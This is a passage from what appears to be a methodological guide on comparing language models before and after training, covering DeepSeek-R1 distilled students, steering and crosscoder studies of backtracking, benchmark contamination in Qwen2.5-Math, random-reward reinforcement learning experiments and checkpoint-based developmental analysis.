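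The researcher can reduce this uncertainty without learning the model's history. If steering produces the behaviour in the starting model, or a few examples have nearly the same effect as 4,000, much of the mechanism was probably there already. If the effect grows steadily with the amount of data and the starting model shows no sign of the direction, training on the new data probably created more of the mechanism. Neither result is conclusive, because a probe or a steering test can miss a mechanism that exists in another form.

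Repeating the experiment from other starting models is more informative. When Szablewski and colleagues moved their quirks from OLMo to Gemma, the ranking of training methods by interpretability stayed much the same for the Italian-food quirk but changed substantially for the cake facts. With only one starting model, they could have taken either result for a general rule. At least one starting model should have public training data, so researchers can search it for examples like those in the treatment. If the same 400 refusals also work in a model whose earlier training data contain no refusals, their effect in that model did not depend on earlier refusals, and there is less need to explain the Qwen result by refusals hidden in its earlier data.

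## Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as a natural experiment

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It also released six smaller reasoning models, which it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning of the same kind. Few researchers can afford to fine-tune a model on the scale of a commercial release. DeepSeek did this training for its own reasons, but it created a natural experiment. The original Qwen and Llama models are also public, so researchers can compare all six models before and after a training step that DeepSeek described.

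The distillation step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 804,745 samples averaging about 5,400 tokens, or some 4.3 billion tokens in total. Each student trained on these samples two or three times and had no reinforcement learning afterwards. Because SFT is the only stage between parent and student, the difference between the two models is the effect of that stage.

### Six students and their parents

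| Student | Parent | What the parent was |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base model specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base model specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | general base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | general base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | general base model |
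| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | finished assistant |

The last pair shows what the samples add to a model that is already an assistant. In the other five pairs, the parent is a base model, so the same training also had to teach it to behave like an assistant. About 22% of the samples cover general tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, so a difference between parent and student may be unrelated to reasoning. Differences between students are even harder to interpret, because the type of parent changes along with the size, and DeepSeek used a different learning rate for each student, from 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest.

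DeepSeek names the base model as the parent of the 8B Llama student, but NVIDIA, which also distributes the student, names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the parent is worth checking with DeepSeek itself. Both candidates are public, so a researcher who doubts DeepSeek's account can compare their weights with the student's. DeepSeek also made small changes to the students' configuration files and tokenizers, so the usual tokenizer check matters.

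The main thing outsiders lack is the set of 800,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) samples. In the long version of its paper, DeepSeek promises the SFT data but gives "xxx" as the address. In the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek points to a public repository for its "data samples" and reinforcement learning prompts but doesn't specify whether these include all 800,000 samples.

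About 600,000 of the distillation samples came from a checkpoint that DeepSeek saved after R1's first stage of reinforcement learning and did not release. DeepSeek kept only correct answers and removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so samples came from the process it had used for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Someone who generates new samples with the released R1 will therefore get similar but not identical data.

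The parents' own training data are also private, so a parent might already have learned from long reasoning of this kind. Because of this possibility, DeepSeek ran a separate experiment applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on a mathematics competition where Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Llama 3.1 also predates o1, so the 8B Llama pair is one of the safer ones for studying what a parent could do before reasoning models existed.

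Some questions can be answered by studying the students alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied whether three of the students use their written reasoning when they produce the final answer. They found attention heads in the middle layers whose attention moves along the reasoning as the model writes its answer, and showed that changing the activations at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer. This is good evidence about how the students work, but it doesn't show whether distillation created those heads. Researchers could check that by running the parents on the same text.

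### A direction for backtracking

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means that they stop partway through a solution and try something else, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit in the 8B Llama pair. They collected solutions written by the student and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran these solutions through both models and computed a direction in each one, from the activations at layer 10 of 32:

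v = mean(h | shortly before backtracking) − mean(h)

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking begins, which is usually near the start of the previous sentence. This window gave a stronger steering effect than the tokens where backtracking occurs.

Adding the direction from the base model made the student write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as the student's own direction did. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.74. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation, and that distillation gave it a new use.

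They ruled out some simpler explanations. The base model's direction does not directly raise the score of "wait" as the next word, so its effect must go through later layers. Directions for other parts of a solution, such as deduction or setting up the problem, had much less effect. Random noise also made the student write "wait" somewhat more often, which suggests that it backtracks fairly readily when something disturbs its activations.

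The meaning of the direction is less clear. It is present in many contexts, including ones without backtracking, and the student sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals the student combines, and that it may represent something more abstract, such as uncertainty or having just reached a candidate answer. They studied only one pair of models and describe the result as an existence proof.

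The null result in the base model depends partly on the measure. Counting "wait" and "hmm" works well for a distilled model that learned these words from R1, but a base model that wrote "let me check that again" would score zero. A stronger test would have a judge read the steered base model's solutions for any change of approach. The cosine of 0.74 would also be easier to interpret alongside the cosine between the two models' deduction directions, since both models were reading the same text, which could itself make their directions similar.

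### The "wait" latent

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, searched more broadly by training crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students and their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents and compared a student with its base model halfway through their layers. Half of the 400 million training tokens were ordinary text, and the other half came from OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset of R1's reasoning on mathematics, science and code. Including this data made the crosscoders more likely to learn latents for reasoning.

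Most latents were about equally strong in both models. Among those that were much stronger in the student, one was active when the model backtracked in its reasoning, often at the word "wait", and another when it checked a result. Steering with one latent could make a student check its answer over and over, even for "What is 5-1?". Steering with another made it solve a number sequence in a few lines instead of discussing it at length.

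To test whether such latents matter, Baek and Tegmark removed those that were most often active at words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The student's scores for these words fell sharply, while the base model's barely changed. But they had removed only latents with longer vectors in the student than in the base, so the student's scores were bound to fall further. The result confirms that the latents affect the student, but it is weak evidence that the base model lacks anything similar.

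Some of the latents that were strongest in the base model were also active in reasoning. Baek and Tegmark think these just represent the word "wait", because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself. The crosscoder may instead have split one shared concept into two latents, which the L1 penalty they used is known to be able to cause. Latent Scaling could test for this. If the concept is shared, Baek and Tegmark's result would fit well with that of Ward and colleagues.

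The 14B student differed from its parent more than the smaller students did from theirs, and Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models may develop more features of their own. Another possible explanation is the choice of parents, shown in the table. DeepSeek made the 1.5B and 7B students from mathematics models, which had less to learn from samples that are about half mathematics. The 14B and 32B students both have general parents, so comparing them would be a better test of the effect of size.

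### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, approach the comparison from the other end. They steer the base model and measure how much of the reasoning model's performance this reproduces, a method they call constructive model diffing. It has four steps:

1. **Find the kinds of reasoning.** They run the reasoning model on about 12,000 questions, average its activations over each sentence, and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the results. The versions they chose have 5 to 15 latents, each of which becomes a category. Another language model names the categories, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Computation".
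2. **Learn a vector for each category.** The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions. At each token where it would have written something else, they label the position with the most active category. They then train that category's vector so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the reasoning model's token more likely. A small network sets the strength.
3. **Build a hybrid.** The base model writes a solution while the reasoning model follows along. If both predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model.
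4. **Measure the share of the gap recovered.** This is

R = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is a test score.

For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which a separate open-source project trained from the same base model using only reinforcement learning, scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, gaining 20.7 of the 34.7 points between them, so R was about 60%. With DeepSeek's 32B student instead, the student scored 97.5% and the hybrid 66.4%, so R was only 15%.

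Venhoff and colleagues did this for nine pairs. The last column gives the average of R over MATH-500, GSM8K (a school mathematics test) and another set of 1,000 problems.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | SFT | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 19% |
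| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 20% |

They report averages of roughly 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. Their results for the four distilled models average about 8.5%, and reach 11% only if one counts QwQ-32B or leaves out the third test, but this doesn't affect the argument.

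The first version of the paper, from October 2025, concluded that reasoning models in general learn when to use abilities that their base models already have, and the title still reflects this. The 2026 version limits the conclusion to reinforcement learning. It argues that distillation installs new mechanisms or substantially changes old ones, because the student has to imitate a teacher that may reason in ways the student's base model never learned.

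### Does distillation install new mechanisms?

The nine pairs support this conclusion less strongly than the averages suggest. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that open reasoning models often differ in several ways at once, as these do. At 1.5B, the distilled model comes from a mathematics model and the RL model from a general one. The 8B distilled model comes from Llama, whereas all the RL models come from Qwen.

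The gaps also differ in size. Reinforcement learning raised the 0.5B model's MATH-500 score only from 27.3% to 36.6%, so its hybrid could recover 95% of the gap by gaining 9 points. Distillation raised Llama's score from 32.3% to 94.0%. It would probably be hard to recover most of a 62-point gap with a handful of steering vectors, whatever training had produced it.

The two kinds of model share a parent only at 32B. The gaps are similar there too, and the difference between 68% and 20% is still large. It is unlikely to be noise, although Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair and report only the set that did best on separate questions. So at this size, steering reproduces the effect of this RL run much better than the effect of DeepSeek's distillation.

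The training method may not be the reason, because the two 32B models also have different developers, training questions and sources of text, since one learned from its own answers and the other from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek ran an experiment that would remove one of these differences. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. But DeepSeek did not release the RL model's weights, so nobody outside the company can examine its internals.

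A low R also doesn't show that the base model lacks the means to solve the problems. The same Qwen2.5-32B weights reached 81.8% on MATH-500 with vectors learned from Open-Reasoner-Zero and 66.4% with vectors learned from R1-Distill, so the base model was capable of more than the R1-Distill vectors elicited. Those vectors may have failed to reproduce R1's style of reasoning, with its restatements and second thoughts, rather than the reasoning needed to get the answer.

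Some evidence suggests that the vectors for the distilled models were worse than those for the RL-trained models. In the 14B pair, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH-500, so the hybrid was almost never steered towards a calculation. In the RL pairs, the steering was spread over more categories. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their low figures for distillation could reflect the limits of their method.

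The control experiments would help here, but they cover only two RL pairs. Random directions made the hybrid worse than the unsteered base model, which shows that the learned vectors matter. With the learned vectors but randomly chosen categories, the hybrid still recovered 20–28% of the gap. The correct categories recovered about as much for the two larger distilled models on the same two tests. Part of the RL gap therefore seems easy to close with almost any of the learned vectors.

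Some of that easy part may come from prompting. The reasoning models got an instruction to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids got only the question. In the smallest RL pair, about 30% of the steering went to the "Answer Declarations" category, in which the model states its final answer. Giving the base model the same instruction would show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

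The reasoning model also helps the hybrid by flagging the tokens where the base model's first choice differs from its own. A simple control would be to have the base model write its second choice at those points, without steering. If that recovered much of the gap, knowing where the base model goes wrong would explain some of the improvement that Venhoff and colleagues attribute to existing mechanisms.

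Venhoff and colleagues report 93.4% on MATH-500 for the 1.5B distilled model with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which is oddly higher than the 83.9% DeepSeek reported with a limit of 32,768. The discrepancy matters little, because using DeepSeek's figure would raise R for MATH-500 only from about 6% to 9%.

This study and the one by Ward and colleagues both examine the 8B Llama pair. One credits distillation with new mechanisms, while the other finds that backtracking relies on a representation that existed before distillation. In both experiments, steering the base model failed to make it behave like the student. The results are compatible if the base model already computed this representation and distillation changed how later layers respond to it. Whether the mechanism is "new" then depends on whether "mechanism" refers to the representation alone or to the whole path from representation to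 behaviour.

Researchers could test this by exchanging early and late layers, as Zhou did with other models made from Llama. They would feed Llama's activations at layer 10 into the student's remaining layers and see whether the combination backtracks. If it does, the changes in the later layers are enough to produce backtracking. If it doesn't, distillation must also have changed something in the first ten layers.

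The crosscoder study by Shi and colleagues also found a difference between the two training methods, with SFT producing specialised latents faster than reinforcement learning did. That study avoids the differences in parent, data and developer that affect the nine pairs, but not the problems of the L1 penalty. Together, the two studies make it likely that SFT on another model's reasoning changes a model's internals more than reinforcement learning does, which is a weaker claim than the one about new mechanisms.

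### Open substitutes for DeepSeek's samples

Researchers can test these explanations by training their own students on public R1 samples, such as those in OpenThoughts-114k. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used a larger set of 350,000 verified samples of mathematics, coding and science. Its *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes the resulting model as a fully open and reproducible counterpart to DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student. Only the distillation is fully open, because the parent is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose training data are private. This version encodes token positions differently so that it can handle longer texts.

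The quickest way to use this model is to compare it with DeepSeek's 7B student, which requires no training. If a latent or direction appears in both, it probably doesn't depend on DeepSeek's selection of samples. If it appears only in DeepSeek's student, one possible cause is the 200,000 general samples, which the open dataset lacks because it covers only reasoning.

With the training data, a researcher can also find out what taught the student to backtrack. They could train Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same public samples, once unaltered and once with every passage where R1 backtracks removed. Testing saved checkpoints from each run would show when the base model's direction starts to cause backtracking. If this happens only in the first run, the student learned the response from examples of backtracking. If it happens in both, training on long solutions is enough.

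For the dispute over reinforcement learning and distillation, the most useful samples would be correct solutions from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, not R1. A researcher could use them for SFT on that model's parent, Qwen2.5-32B, which would be distillation from a teacher whose reasoning stays close to what the base model can already do. If a hybrid then recovered around 68% of the gap, as a hybrid did for the teacher, SFT would not be what makes R1's students hard to reproduce, and the more likely reason would be how far R1's text is from the parent's own. If it recovered only 20%, the argument for a difference between the training methods would be much stronger.

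Olmo 3 allows a comparison that requires new steering vectors but no new model training. The Think model's SFT checkpoint, which is partly distilled from R1, and the RL-Zero models come from the same developer and the same base model. Their training questions still differ, and because the base model's mid-training included reasoning traces, distillation could appear to reuse existing mechanisms more than it would in Llama. But those traces are public, so a researcher can at least search them for the kinds of reasoning that the SFT checkpoint appears to have learned.

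## Unknown contamination and findings that hold in only one model family

Eight of the nine pairs that Venhoff and colleagues compared started from a Qwen2.5 model, and one of their main tests was MATH-500. There is good evidence that Qwen2.5's private training data contained many of the MATH-500 questions. A steering vector that raises the score on this test may therefore be improving the model's reasoning or helping it reproduce answers it memorised in pretraining.

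The same doubt applies to circuits. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, the number of divisors of 24 above 1. For 2³⁶, the answer would be 8. Suppose a researcher copies an activation from the 2²⁴ run into the 2³⁶ run, and the answer changes from 8 to 7. If the model worked out its answer to the original problem, the copied activation may contain the exponent or the number of divisors. If it had memorised the problem, the activation may contain only a cue for the stored answer. The patching result is the same either way, so the researcher could mistake recall of a stored answer for a circuit that counts divisors.

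The model's written solution doesn't show whether it saw the question in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, given only the first 40% of this question, completed the wording exactly, wrote a sensible solution and answered 7.

### Random rewards

Training can also appear to teach a model something when it only brings out an ability the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, from 49.4%. Deciding each reward by coin toss instead still raised the score by 21.4 points, and rewarding the model for matching a wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points.

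Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse, although OLMo 2 clearly improved with correct ones. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all these models had been trained, uninformative rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Comparing this model's internals before and after training with correct rewards would reveal real changes, which researchers could easily describe as the mechanism of newly learned reasoning. A run with random rewards is a good control for that claim, because any change that appears in both runs did not depend on feedback about which answers were right.

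### Completing a question from its beginning

Wu and colleagues looked for memorised questions by cutting each one off partway and letting the model continue. They counted a success only if the continuation matched the missing text exactly. The table shows the results for prompts containing the first 60% of each question.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
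| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two newest tests are an important control because Qwen2.5-Math should have completed some of their questions too if it were simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

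This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had seen many MATH-500 questions, probably with their solutions. It doesn't show that random rewards worked by getting the model to recall those solutions. To test that, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark that no model could have memorised. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing.

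The answers are often long decimals, so a check for exact equality would hardly ever give a reward. For the correct-reward runs, Wu and colleagues therefore used

r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the true one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

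Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical strength. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because more than contamination changed between the two tests. RandomCalculation contains only arithmetic, while MATH-500 contains algebra, geometry and number theory. The correct reward also changed to a graded score, while the random reward remained a coin toss. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have made a closer comparison.

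### Rival explanations

Part of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards may reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template sharply lowers the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restores the score the model gets without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward result, reports an irrelevant prompt that raises the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, almost as much as random rewards did.

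Shao and colleagues' own explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the extra training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Just making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo 2.

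Code can't be the whole explanation either. When Shao and colleagues rewarded answers only if they contained no Python, rewards for the right format stopped helping, but rewards for matching wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. The team also found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions. That is hard to explain if the model only recalls memorised answers, though it could have memorised a method.

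On average, random rewards should push a token's probability up as often as down. The proposed explanation for why they still favour some habits is clipping, a part of the GRPO algorithm that limits how far an update can move a probability. With the usual limit of 20%, the algorithm stops raising a token of probability 0.5 once it reaches 0.6. For a token of probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the lower limit still applies. On balance, likely tokens therefore become likelier. This could strengthen a habit of writing code, but Wu and colleagues point out that it could equally strengthen memorised answers.

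Experiments on the effect of clipping have given conflicting results. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that runs without clipping often improved and that runs with it sometimes got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Shao and colleagues still proposed clipping as their explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper. Both teams saw large differences between runs, so a few runs from each are not enough to settle the question.

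Chen and colleagues favour model strength as the explanation instead. They calculate that if a model writes G answers to a problem and n are correct, the correct answers lose an average of n(G − n)/G in training signal under random rewards. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model loses less. However, the loss is also 1.75 if only two are correct, so the formula alone can't explain why weak models gain so little.

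Their best evidence that the effect is not confined to Qwen is that random rewards raised DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run became unstable. But Chen and colleagues also report that this model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the gain could still come from recall. The base's 3.8% completion rate suggests very little contamination there, so DeepSeek's distillation samples are the more likely source.

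### Two OLMo checkpoints and one set of responses

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the model-strength account by keeping the responses fixed. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to synthetic school arithmetic problems, and the team gave the responses random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and set. Within a set, both checkpoints received the same responses, the same rewards and the same starting values for the small number of added parameters.

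| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set. Both checkpoints learned from the same correct and incorrect answers with the same lucky rewards, so the quality of the responses can't explain the difference, and the starting model must matter in some other way. Memorised answers can't explain the gains either, since the problems were synthetic. This weakens Wu and colleagues' argument, because random rewards can evidently help on clean problems in at least one model.

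The result doesn't rule out clipping, which could act differently on two models that assign different probabilities to the same tokens. However, Mao and colleagues found a similar order of checkpoints with supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that clipping isn't essential. The result also doesn't rule out that recall contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500.

The 80% is also the best of 16 runs, and the average gain for that combination was under 5 points. In separate experiments on twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. A study that ran one seed on one checkpoint could therefore have reported a large gain, a large loss or little change.

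In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training can't have taught the model any mathematics, so it must have made existing abilities easier to use. That fits the large effect of prompts on Qwen.

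*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, treats the cause of the Qwen result as an open question. The explanations are compatible, and several may be partly right. It is well established that Qwen2.5-Math memorised much of MATH-500, but nobody knows how many of the 21.4 points come from recalled answers. It would help to compare the gain on questions the model can complete from a prefix with the gain on those it can't.

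### Training on the test task

OLMo 2's mid-training used a selected mixture that included task-focused data, which may be why the later checkpoint responded so well. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call any training that draws on knowledge of a test "training on the test task" (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025). For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data because an important benchmark uses that format. Unlike contamination, this can happen without any questions from the benchmark, so removing test questions from the data doesn't prevent it.

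One study compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

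Two further experiments support their interpretation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models on the task data produced a similar gap, and fine-tuning all of them removed it. On two other benchmarks, newer models had an advantage when the researchers presented the questions with a list of lettered options, but not when they scored each possible answer by its probability. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

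A mechanistic comparison can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher finds attention heads in Qwen that copy the letter of the chosen option, but doesn't find them in an older Llama. The difference may come from how many lettered lists each model's training data contained, and have little to do with how either model represents knowledge. The researcher could test this by giving both models the same training on the task and looking for the heads again. If the heads now appear in both, exposure to the task is the likely explanation.

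This remedy changes the models under study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed only scores, but a circuit found after fine-tuning may not exist in the released model. It is best to report the circuits from both before and after fine-tuning. If the families still differ afterward, the difference may be deeper, or the models may have needed more task training.

### A circuit that may be for recall

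Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism behind the random-reward gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training with uninformative rewards and right afterwards. Copying activations from the trained model into the original pointed to the feed-forward blocks in layers 18–20, which they describe as the trigger for recalling an answer. When they reset those blocks to their original weights, accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy on the comparison questions hardly changed, and on LiveMathBench it stayed at 70%.

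The "leaked" label is unreliable because a model can start getting a question right without recalling the answer, if it has started to write code or to present its answer properly. The experiment therefore separates questions that the training affected from those it didn't, which is not the same as separating recall from computation. The original model also got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions right in the reset experiment, even though they were chosen because it had failed them. Its earlier failures may have depended on the sampling or the prompt.

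Yan and colleagues used MinervaMath as a second contaminated test because scores on it rose sharply. But when given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math could complete only 0.4% of them, so something other than memorised questions may have raised the scores.

Yan and colleagues also trained a probe at layer 19 to detect leaked questions, and weakened 50 neurons whenever the probe flagged one. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. With the neurons weakened, the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. This is decent evidence that some of the gains depend on a mechanism specific to familiar questions. But the model kept 85% of its correct answers, and the probe may partly have learned to recognise the style of MATH-500.

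A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model showed a similar pattern, but Llama and OLMo 2 did not, so Yan and colleagues limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family.

### Checks for a mechanistic study

Prefix completion is the easiest check and needs only the weights. Researchers can run it on every question in the study, using plain text, and drop the ones the model completes. They also need a baseline from questions that can't have been in the training data, because some endings are easy to guess. Llama-3.1-8B completed 10% of AIME 2025 questions when given the first 80% of each, although Meta had released the model the year before. A model that completes none of the questions may still have been trained on translations, reworded versions or solutions without the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that training on even reworded test questions can raise scores. Membership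 inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data, can sometimes detect copies that the model can't recite.

Freshly generated questions test for recall more directly. For the question about 2²⁴, a researcher could repeat the patching with many other exponents, since accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the same circuit. If copying an activation from a new exponent reliably produces that exponent's answer, the circuit isn't looking up one stored answer, though it may still be following a memorised method for this kind of question. The wording should change as well as the numbers, because Qwen2.5-Math stopped using code when Shao and colleagues retold questions with a different story. The model could also compute the answers to new questions but still recall the old ones, in which case the circuit explains only the new answers.

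Questions written after the model's release are more natural than generated ones. The safe cutoff is the day the developer published the exact weights file being studied, because the stated end of the training data may be wrong or may leave out post-training. New questions can still resemble old ones, and the model may have been trained heavily on the same type of task. The question sets are also often small. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds more than 3 percentage points, and Wu and colleagues found that Llama solved exactly one of them with faulty reasoning.

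Testing a finding in a second model family helps guard against results that depend on one developer's data. Much of the existing work would benefit from this check, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. If the finding holds in both families, the models may still have learned from the same web pages or from the same teacher's outputs. Researchers can search a fully open family's training data for such overlap, but that data may also be contaminated, as Olmo 3's was with ZebraLogic puzzles. If the finding fails in the second family, the cause could be the data, the architecture or a model too weak to answer the questions, and the paper should claim the mechanism only for the first family.

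## Finding when a mechanism formed during training

Knowing when a mechanism appeared can help to explain it. For example, if a circuit for solving mathematics problems forms long before the model can recite the test questions, memorised answers probably didn't create it. In developmental analysis, researchers measure the same mechanism at many saved checkpoints to find when it appears, strengthens suddenly, fades or gives way to another. Much of this work uses Pythia, a fully open model family with 154 public checkpoints for each size, from the random starting weights to step 143,000.

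The measurement has to stay comparable while the model changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model through reinforcement learning on code. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% for a probe fitted only on the base model, but only to 79.2% for a probe refitted at every checkpoint. About half of the first drop therefore came from using an outdated probe.

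### What two endpoints leave open

In this invented example, a researcher switches off one attention head and measures how many points of accuracy the model loses. The columns between the base model and the assistant stand for checkpoints that the developer never released.

| History | Base | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
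| Sudden jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rise, then fall | 10 | 50 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

Someone with only the final weights can measure the 60, and someone with a matched pair can measure the 10 and the 60. Neither can tell which of the three rows occurred, even though the rows need different explanations. A jump is a reason to look at what the model was training on at that moment, and a fall suggests that something else took over part of the head's function.

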